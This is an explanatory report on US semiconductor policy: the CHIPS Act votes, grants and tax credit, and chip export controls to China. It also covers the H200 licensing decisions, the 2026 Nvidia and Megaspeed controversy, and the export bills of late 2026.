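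Chipmakers disliked these limits but accepted them. Samsung and SK hynix, South Korean companies with large memory-chip plants in China, took grants. The guardrails restrict where a recipient makes chips but not where it sells them. Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, took no manufacturing grant. The Biden administration dealt with sales separately, through the export rules it issued that October.

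### The votes

The Senate passed the bill on 27 July 2022 by 64 votes to 33, and the House followed the next day, 243-187.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Democrats and independents | 47 | 1 |
| Senate Republicans | 17 | 32 |
| House Democrats | 219 | 0 |
| House Republicans | 24 | 187 |

One House Democrat, Sara Jacobs of California, whose grandfather co-founded the chip designer Qualcomm, voted "present".

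Supporters talked constantly about China, but much of their worry was about Taiwan, whose factories make the great majority of the world's most advanced chips. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off that supply. The American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Voters had also seen what a loss of supply might be like in 2021, when carmakers stopped assembly lines because they couldn't get enough cheap chips, though the pandemic had much more to do with that shortage than China did.

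Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, was the only senator in the Democratic caucus to vote no. He objected to giving profitable companies money with nothing in return, and wanted the government to receive shares. He also raised a budget objection that would have stopped the bill, but the Senate set it aside by the same 64-33 margin (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2022). House progressives did not follow him. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Pramila Jayapal both voted yes, according to CBS News' *House OKs Measure Subsidizing Semiconductor Chip Production, Sending Bill To Biden* (2022).

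Many Republicans shared part of Sanders's complaint. They called the bill "corporate welfare" (Murray, Siegel and colleagues, 2022, *24 House Republicans break with leadership, vote with Democrats to pass computer*) and said it would add to the deficit while inflation was high. Some also thought its protections against Chinese theft of research were too weak.

A few hours after the Senate vote, Manchin and Schumer revived the budget bill by announcing a deal on climate, health and taxes. Republicans felt tricked, and their House leaders urged members to vote against the chip bill. Twenty-four House Republicans defied them and voted for it, according to The Hill's *These are the 24 House Republicans who broke with the party to*. Some of the 187 Republicans who voted against it were therefore probably protesting the budget deal.

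### What local money could and could not do

Several states expected large factories. Samsung had chosen Taylor, Texas, Intel had chosen a site near Columbus, Ohio, and GlobalFoundries was planning to expand in Schumer's New York. Governors of both parties, including Gavin Newsom of California and Kay Ivey of Alabama, lobbied for the bill. In June 2022 Intel postponed its groundbreaking ceremony in Ohio and blamed the delay in Congress.

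Local spending holds a China coalition together because it gives members a second reason to vote yes. A senator who doubts that subsidies will affect China much may still want the factory, and a governor or a construction union can press that senator in ways a think tank cannot. The bill cleared the 60-vote threshold to overcome a filibuster by only four votes, so senators from states expecting plants, such as Cornyn and Rob Portman of Ohio, may have decided the outcome.

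Local money did not persuade most Republicans, and some supported the bill without it. In Texas, Cornyn had written the original chip bill and Governor Greg Abbott wanted the factories, but Michael McCaul and Kay Granger were the only House Republicans from the state to vote yes, The Texas Tribune reported. Ted Cruz voted no in the Senate. McConnell and Lindsey Graham voted yes, although neither Kentucky nor South Carolina was expecting one of the big new fabs.

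Some China hawks voted against the act, including Tom Cotton, Josh Hawley and Marco Rubio, then a Florida senator. *Democrats Pass CHIPS Act, Despite Opposition From 2022 GOP Senate Candidates* (2022), from the Democratic campaign group American Bridge, criticised Rubio and other opponents.

The more revealing comparison is with 2020, when senators voted 96-4 to approve the same kind of grants without funding them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's nearly unanimous votes on chip exports in 2026 also involved no large federal spending, and they brought no factories to members' districts. The China argument can evidently win lopsided votes without local money when a measure costs the Treasury little. It won much less support for spending $52.7 billion. Party mattered too, since a Republican was president in 2020 and a Democrat stood to take the credit in 2022, and the votes alone don't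 show how much of the difference was due to party and how much to cost.

### Awards and factories

The Commerce Department awarded the money slowly. It invited applications in February 2023, signed its first preliminary agreement that December, and announced its first final award in September 2024. By the end of January 2025 it had promised 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in grants for 40 projects. It had also promised two of those companies $5.5 billion in loans. Counting loans, TSMC's package was the largest, at about $11.6 billion, followed by Intel's at $7.9 billion, Micron's at $6.2 billion and Samsung's at $4.7 billion.

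About 59% of the grant money went to the most advanced processors and another 20% to the most advanced memory chips, which fits the concern about Taiwan and AI. Only about 10% went to current and older types, which include many of the chips that carmakers ran out of in 2021.

Several of the largest factories fell behind schedule, as the Congressional Research Service found:

| Factory | Planned start | Revised start | Main reasons given |
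|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first plant, Phoenix | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled installers |
| TSMC, second plant, Phoenix | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain federal funding; later, AI demand brought it forward |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies |

It is hard to establish whether the subsidies caused the investment. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found that chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed its bill, apparently in expectation of the money. That suggests the subsidies influenced their plans. But while grants can narrow the cost gap between an American fab and a Taiwanese one, they do not supply customers. TSMC brought its second plant forward because customers wanted AI chips, and Intel delayed its Ohio project despite having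 one of the largest awards.

### Trump, repeal and the Intel stake

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to "get rid of" the act and use the remaining money to reduce debt. He thought tariffs would bring factories to the United States without subsidies. Congress did not repeal it. In July, Republicans raised the tax credit from 25% to 35% in their party-line budget law. Many of them had opposed the credit in 2022, but the increase was part of a large package of tax cuts, so their votes are weak evidence of what each of them thought of chip subsidies. Still, companies were already building in Republican states, and repeal would have put those projects at risk.

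The Trump administration renegotiated CHIPS Act grants. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they should cover 4% or less of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million.

Intel's renegotiation began in 2025, when Cotton, a hawk, wrote to the company's board questioning the loyalty of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, because of his investments in Chinese companies. On 7 August Trump demanded that Tan resign, but he praised Tan after they met at the White House. On 18 August a Commerce Department official told Intel's finance chief not to make "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to court filings described in the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026).

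Under the deal announced that week, the government took 9.9% of Intel, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. It paid with $8.9 billion in support that Intel had already won under the act, including $3.2 billion for a secure plant to make military chips. It can also buy another 5% cheaply if Intel stops owning a majority of its manufacturing business. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to deter the company from selling that business, a reasonable aim for anyone worried about Taiwan. But the government also released Intel from the construction milestones in its original award, giving up much of its leverage over whether the factories get built.

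Sanders welcomed the deal as the sort of condition he had asked for in 2022. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that Young, who co-wrote the law, said Congress had never intended the government to take a major stake in a company. Commerce has continued anyway, and in July 2026 it offered seven firms a total of $874 million from the act's research money in return for minority stakes.

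An Intel shareholder is suing the board, alleging that it gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say the company negotiated an agreement that benefited both sides (The Daily Beast, *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*), and the Commerce Department argues that the act gave it broad authority over the form of its transactions. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan 2026) dates the hearing to 10 December 2026. The government's shares were worth $27.1 billion at the start of December, down from $61.7 billion in June. Taxpayers have made a large paper profit, but the Ohio factory is not due until 2030.

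### The fight over the tax credit

Fiscal 2026 was the act's final year of grant funding, and 12 companies with preliminary agreements were still waiting for final awards in June 2026. The 35% tax credit is now the main subsidy at stake. Under current law, a company must start construction by 31 December 2026 to claim it.

AI has become a much bigger part of the argument than it was in 2022, before ChatGPT. At a House hearing in April 2026, Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, warned that dependence on vulnerable chip supplies could be "catastrophic for U.S. leadership in AI". Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, also invoked China but blamed Trump's tariffs for raising costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026). The industry defends the tax credit by arguing that an American fab costs at least 30% more than one in Taiwan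 or South Korea and up to 50% more than one in China, according to Tech Times' *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit Anchoring $640 Billion* (2026).

On 19 November Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a five-year extension. 박 (2026) pointed out in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* that their states contain the main American plants of Samsung and TSMC. Companies have announced more than 160 chip projects in 30 states since 2022, so many more senators now have local projects to protect.

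The bill is before the Senate Finance Committee. The committee's chairman, Mike Crapo of Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters, voted against the act in 2022 but supports an extension. So does its top Democrat, Ron Wyden of Oregon, where Intel has its largest research site.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* argues for letting the credit expire. It estimates that making the credit permanent could cost $125 billion to $325 billion over ten years, and contends that companies would probably have made most of the investments anyway. Intel alone accounts for $9.9 billion of the $14.7 billion in credits that companies have disclosed. Payments could continue for years after the credit expires, because a company that starts building by the deadline can still claim it even if the factory takes up to ten years to enter service.

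## Chip export controls from 2022 to the H200 sales

On 7 October 2022, two months after the CHIPS Act became law, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Officials have rewritten these controls several times since, usually because companies had found legal ways around them. The second Trump administration withdrew some of them, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with more than three times the processing power of the 2022 limit. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, though there is less agreement about how much and for how long.

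### The rule of October 2022

Earlier controls mostly dealt with Chinese companies one at a time. During Trump's first term BIS added Huawei and others to its Entity List, whose members cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. A company could sometimes escape these controls by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams there. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

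The 2022 rule required exporters to get a licence before sending a sufficiently powerful chip to anyone in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse applications by default. BIS justified this in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to monitor its citizens. It added that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard for exporters to tell which buyers were military.

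TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so a rule about goods leaving the United States would not have covered them. BIS relied instead on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines or design software, so Chinese companies could not simply order restricted chips from TSMC.

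### How BIS calculates the threshold

In 2022 a chip needed a licence if it met two tests. One was its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

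The A100 was over the limit of 4,800. The chip can do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, explained that when a chip's scores differ, the highest one counts.

The other test was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit as 600 gigabytes per second, which was exactly the A100's speed. This speed matters because chips that train a model together sit idle while they wait for each other's results.

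Nvidia responded by reducing the link speed to 400 and selling the chip in China as the A800. The A800 still scored 4,992 on processing but no longer met both tests, so it needed no licence. Nvidia also made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100, and DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS came to believe that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped the link test, so the A800 and H800 then needed licences because of their processing scores alone.

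That left another possible workaround. As SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* pointed out, a company could build a powerful supercomputer from many chips that were each below the limit. BIS could have lowered the limit to 1,600, but this would have caught old data-centre chips and gaming chips that it had no wish to control. It added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The A100's processor measures 826 square millimetres:

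4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a regular licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. If Nvidia cut the A100's design in half, each half would have a TPP of about 2,496, below the 4,800 limit, but would still need a licence because its density would be 6.04. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* described the density test as a way to preempt future workarounds.

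Nvidia found one anyway. Its H20 uses a processor as large as the H100's with most of the computing power removed, which gives it a low density as well as a low TPP. This is a wasteful way to make a chip, but the H20 kept very fast memory, which the thresholds did not measure. Fast memory helps with inference, the work of running a model after training. The following scores come from the chips' published specifications:

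| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

In the 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, though it expected to approve most sales there to buyers without Chinese parent companies. Companies headquartered in China now needed licences to get the chips anywhere in the world. BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that this was to stop them from building data centres abroad and training their models there. They could still rent computing power from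 someone else's data centre.

### The limits on chipmaking tools

Restricting chip sales would not work for long if China could make equivalent chips itself, so the 2022 rule also restricted the machines used to make advanced processors and two kinds of advanced memory chip. Americans needed a licence to help Chinese factories make these chips, even if the equipment came from another country. Many American engineers in those factories stopped work within days.

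The United States needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make chipmaking machines that American firms do not. Both governments introduced their own controls in 2023. The Dutch had already kept ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese factories can partly compensate by using older machines to expose each layer of a chip several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made this way.

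In December 2024 BIS restricted more tools and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also stopped sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. China has had more trouble making this than ordinary memory.

The controls on chipmaking equipment have had gaps. The Congressional Research Service found that Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American equipment. Direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 but were still $4.2 billion in 2024. Chinese companies also bought equipment before new rules arrived. BIS refused a request for long notice periods, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

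### The diffusion rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on AI exports to nearly every country. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips without a licence. China, Russia and other adversaries could expect to be refused licences. Most other countries each faced a limit on how much computing power they could import, although data centres that met American conditions could get general approval. BIS also planned to restrict exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and to limit Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres.

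Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi supported this framework. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell warned that its strict limits would give ground to China, because countries that could not buy enough American chips would look elsewhere. The middle group of countries included NATO members such as Poland and Estonia. One European official texted "W.T.F." in response, Semafor reported.

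Krishnamoorthi hoped Congress would write the policy into law so that it would not keep changing with each president. Four months later, in May 2025, the Trump administration withdrew the rule just before companies had to comply. Officials called it too complicated and said it would damage relations with friendly countries. These objections had considerable merit, but withdrawing the whole rule also removed its limits on remote access to foreign data centres, and BIS did not restrict that access again until November 2026.

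### The H20 ban and the 15% share

The Trump administration was at first stricter than its predecessor about China itself. After DeepSeek's January 2025 model showed that Chinese AI was more advanced than many Americans had thought, the Commerce Department told Nvidia in April that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the existing limits and already had a large stock of it. The company took a charge of about $4.5 billion and warned of $8 billion in lost sales the next quarter.

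In July, after Jensen Huang met Trump, the administration reversed the ban. It began issuing licences in August, two days after the two men met again, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*. Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

The payment worried people who did not necessarily object to the sale. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a separate law bars BIS from charging fees to consider or issue export licences. Former officials also thought it unwise to let China or an American company believe that security decisions could be bought. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer, wrote to him to object.

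The Chinese government was also unenthusiastic about the H20. Regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the chip's security, and officials urged Chinese companies not to buy it. In September, the government effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks proposed a different limit in his GAIN AI Act, which would require exporters of advanced chips to certify that they had offered the chips to American customers first and that the sale would not add to a backlog of American orders. Exporters also could not give foreign buyers better prices or terms. The bill let the hawks, whom critics usually accused of costing American companies money, defend American companies that wanted chips.

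Banks's proposal divided the technology industry. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips for their data centres, supported it. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that Banks was trying to solve a problem that did not exist. If that was true, Nvidia should have been able to provide the certificate fairly easily, though it could reasonably object to paperwork that might delay every large foreign order.

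The Senate included the measure in the defense bill it passed in October 2025, but the House version did not have it, and negotiators dropped it in early December under pressure from Nvidia and the White House.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. AMD could also sell its comparable MI325X. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. The administration argued that the H200 was still behind Nvidia's latest chips, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

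Officials had reportedly concluded that selling an older chip could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described an arrangement in which TSMC makes the chips and ships them to the United States for inspection before they go to China. The US government collects its 25% as an import duty when the chips enter the United States. An import duty may be easier to defend in court than a direct charge on exports.

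The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. For exports to China, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS evidently set the TPP limit to fit a chip it already intended to allow.

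Exporters may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as they ship to American customers, and an American laboratory must test samples. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely. Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. This requirement is close to what Banks had wanted, and BIS issued it six weeks after negotiators dropped his bill. Because it is a BIS rule, the agency can change it without asking Congress.

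Republicans who disliked the decision tended to criticise it indirectly. A spokesperson for Representative Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, said a bill to strengthen BIS would give the administration the staff it needed to make informed decisions. Brian Mast's licensing bill was an exception. Democrats could attack Trump more freely, but they did not all agree about chips either. Ro Khanna, for example, supported selling older ones.

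### What the licensing records show

Two weeks after Trump's announcement, Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, and Elizabeth Warren used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to demand the government's information on the H200 sales, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power* (2025). On 19 November 2026, Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, used his powers under the same law to publish licensing records that are normally confidential.

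Companies had asked to ship about 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, roughly a quarter, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). Tencent was cleared for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, ByteDance for about the same number, and the ride-hailing company DiDi for nearly 100,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* also listed 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

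Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. He doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. The department said its decisions followed the January rule.

None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The records therefore show a lot about what the administration was willing to allow but very little about how much computing power China gained.

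Beijing may be part of the reason. When Trump announced the sales, Chinese regulators were considering whether to make companies buy domestic chips alongside any H200s they imported.

### Whether the controls work

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. In its report on a model it released in December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. The following month Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research.

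Executives may exaggerate a shortage to get help from Beijing or concessions from Washington, but their companies' spending also suggests a shortage. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, had a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's newest chips abroad but canceled it because of the November 2026 rule on remote access, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Applications for 3.4 million chips in six months also suggest strong demand, although they are not firm orders.

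The H800 chips DeepSeek used were legal to sell to China until October 2023. People often cite its success as proof that the controls failed, but it is better evidence of the flaw in the first rule than of how well a tighter one would work. It also showed that good engineers can do a lot with limited hardware.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling would hardly matter at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would supply a significant share of China's advanced computing power. Prosecutors have confirmed that smuggling happens, and the Singapore-based company Megaspeed faces allegations of helping to supply restricted chips, but neither establishes how many chips are smuggled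 in total.

Huawei's output is probably the best test of whether China can do without American chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. He warned against taking comfort in that number because China was catching up quickly. Huawei had relied on foreign factories for some of its chips, using other design companies as fronts to get processors from TSMC. It also needs high-bandwidth memory. During the 2025 trade talks, China reportedly asked Washington to relax its controls on that memory, which suggests the controls were having some effect.

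The main argument against the controls is that they will eventually defeat their own purpose by protecting Huawei at home and pushing China to invest in its own chips. Brookings argued that Huawei could then use its strong position abroad in phones and network equipment to sell complete AI systems. On this view, the United States should sell China good chips while withholding the best ones. CSET also expected the 2023 rules to increase the pressure on Chinese companies to find domestic alternatives, and those companies have worked much harder on such alternatives since 2022.

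Hawks reply that China wanted independence anyway. In 2014, eight years before the October rule, its government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. Beijing's advice to avoid the H20 also suggests that it will protect Huawei's home market whatever Washington allows. Huawei's main difficulty for now is making enough chips, so extra customers do not help it much. Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without foreign tools China "can't make their own chips". This is too strong, because Huawei and SMIC do make chips, though far fewer than Chinese developers want.

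The reply is convincing about the next few years but less so about the next fifteen. BIS approved 879,868 chips, more than four times as many as Kessler had expected Huawei to make in all of 2025, so delivering them would have relieved much of the shortage. People who expect AGI soon therefore have a strong reason to want the chips withheld. Those who expect a long commercial contest have more reason to worry about a stronger Huawei, but they could still support the controls on chipmaking tools, which slow Huawei directly.

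## The Nvidia scandal and the export bills of late 2026

In early December 2026 the leaders negotiating the annual defense bill agreed to include three measures that would write much of the chip-control policy into law. The measures would make it harder for BIS to loosen its rules again, as it did for the H200. They were already in the Senate's draft when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, broke in late October. The scandal weakened Nvidia, the measures' main corporate opponent, as the final negotiations approached. As of 4 December neither chamber had voted on the final text.

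### The Megaspeed allegations

On 29 October Swan, Haberman and colleagues reported for The New York Times, in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, that American officials had concluded that an executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. The reporters relied on anonymous people who knew about classified surveillance. They wrote that Trump had learned of the findings about a year earlier and done nothing, and that he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales or trade with China. According to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Row*, officials suspected that the executive's task was to gather information and perhaps to influence Nvidia's position on exports.

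These are suspicions, and the Chinese government denies them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target of a spy* reports that no finding shows Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, and that US officials do not believe he knew of her alleged intelligence work. Nvidia says that customers like Megaspeed receive only ordinary business information and that it has no reason to believe national security or its trade secrets were compromised.

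Megaspeed matters to export policy whatever the truth about the executive. It rented computing power to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which American rules appeared to allow. Investigators also suspected smuggling, partly because Commerce Department officials found Nvidia equipment still in boxes at its data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia says it investigated the smuggling claims and debunked them. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department took it over in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

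Huang told employees on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and resigned four days later. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Five Democratic senators said Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner". House Democrats also began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had influenced his decisions. Trump's intervention probably helped the hawks more than the spying allegations did, because it supported their argument that Congress should not leave chip licences to the president and the company.

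Three congressional committees arranged to question Huang in the first week of December. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, he said the best chips should go to American companies. Jim Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, and had called the bill "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he did not remember making that comment and did not know the bill's details.

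### Congressional review and the ban on the best chips

Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish think tank, explained that the bill would apply the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would send Congress each proposed licence for advanced chips, and Congress would have 30 days to block it through a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto such a resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, and Trump vetoed three such resolutions in 2019. The procedure would probably delay and publicise chip sales more often than prevent them.

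Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April. It kept the notice and the 30-day wait but left out the disapproval resolution and relied more on conditions. Officials would have to certify that a sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers or the US lead in total computing power. They would also have to certify that the government had no information that the buyer supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance work. Officials would find it difficult to certify this for many large Chinese technology companies, several of which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

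The April bill would also have ended all existing licences for these chips and stopped new ones until the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". In that strategy, officials would have had to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones, a question on which hawks and supporters of chip sales disagree.

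The bill's technical limits divided chips into those that BIS could license after notifying Congress and those it could not license at all. Applied to the chips' published specifications, they give these results:

| Chip | TPP | Sales to China under the April bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Allowed after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Allowed after notice to Congress |
| A new chip equal to the H200, first sold in 2027 | 15,832 | Banned |
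| Nvidia B200, from the Blackwell generation | about 36,000 | Banned |

The bill would cover the H20 because of its fast memory. The ban normally begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, but for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 it begins at 4,800 or lower. Nvidia could therefore ask to sell China its older models, but the ban would cover any new chip designed to fit just under the higher limit.

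Reports differ on how long the ban would last. The April text had no end date, though BIS could change the technical limits two years after delivering the strategy. By July the sponsors had accepted a shorter term, and the version in the Senate's defense bill extended Trump's existing ban "for 18 months", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Lau and colleagues wrote that an updated version circulating in November would make the ban permanent. But Eastland wrote that the version negotiators had approved by early December would last at least 18 months. Her report is the latest and agrees with the sponsor's account of the Senate text, so 18 months is the better-supported figure until the negotiators publish the wording. Eighteen months from December 2026 would be mid-2028, while Trump is still president.

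### Tracking chips and restricting tools

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters article in The Standard. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves the chip is near the server. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the missing replies would give investigators a reason to inspect the site.

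An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its tracking software. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although Nvidia has not yet shown that the software can resist a determined smuggler.

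The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales to China. After a negotiating period, the administration would have to impose controls on the foreign companies itself. An earlier draft would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. The version that negotiators approved lets them do so with American permission. This was a valuable concession to ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. It also gives the executive branch back much of its discretion, because officials can approve the work to avoid a dispute with the Dutch.

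### The rule on rented chips

BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its rules. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by a wide margin in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate such services. That bill is not among the three measures in the defense package, but the AI Overwatch Act now has provisions against remote access, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

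BIS issued its own rule on 16 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP in total, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explained. In H200 chips, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

DeepSeek trained the language model behind its January 2025 success on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing score. A company renting that many chips would be far over the limit. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run between connected sites. A Chinese company might still rent several smaller, unconnected clusters, which would be useful for running models but much less useful for training a large one.

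The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data-centre operator needs a licence before it starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company, and operators already doing so have 90 days to get one. If an operator refuses to identify its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). "Commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are also exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

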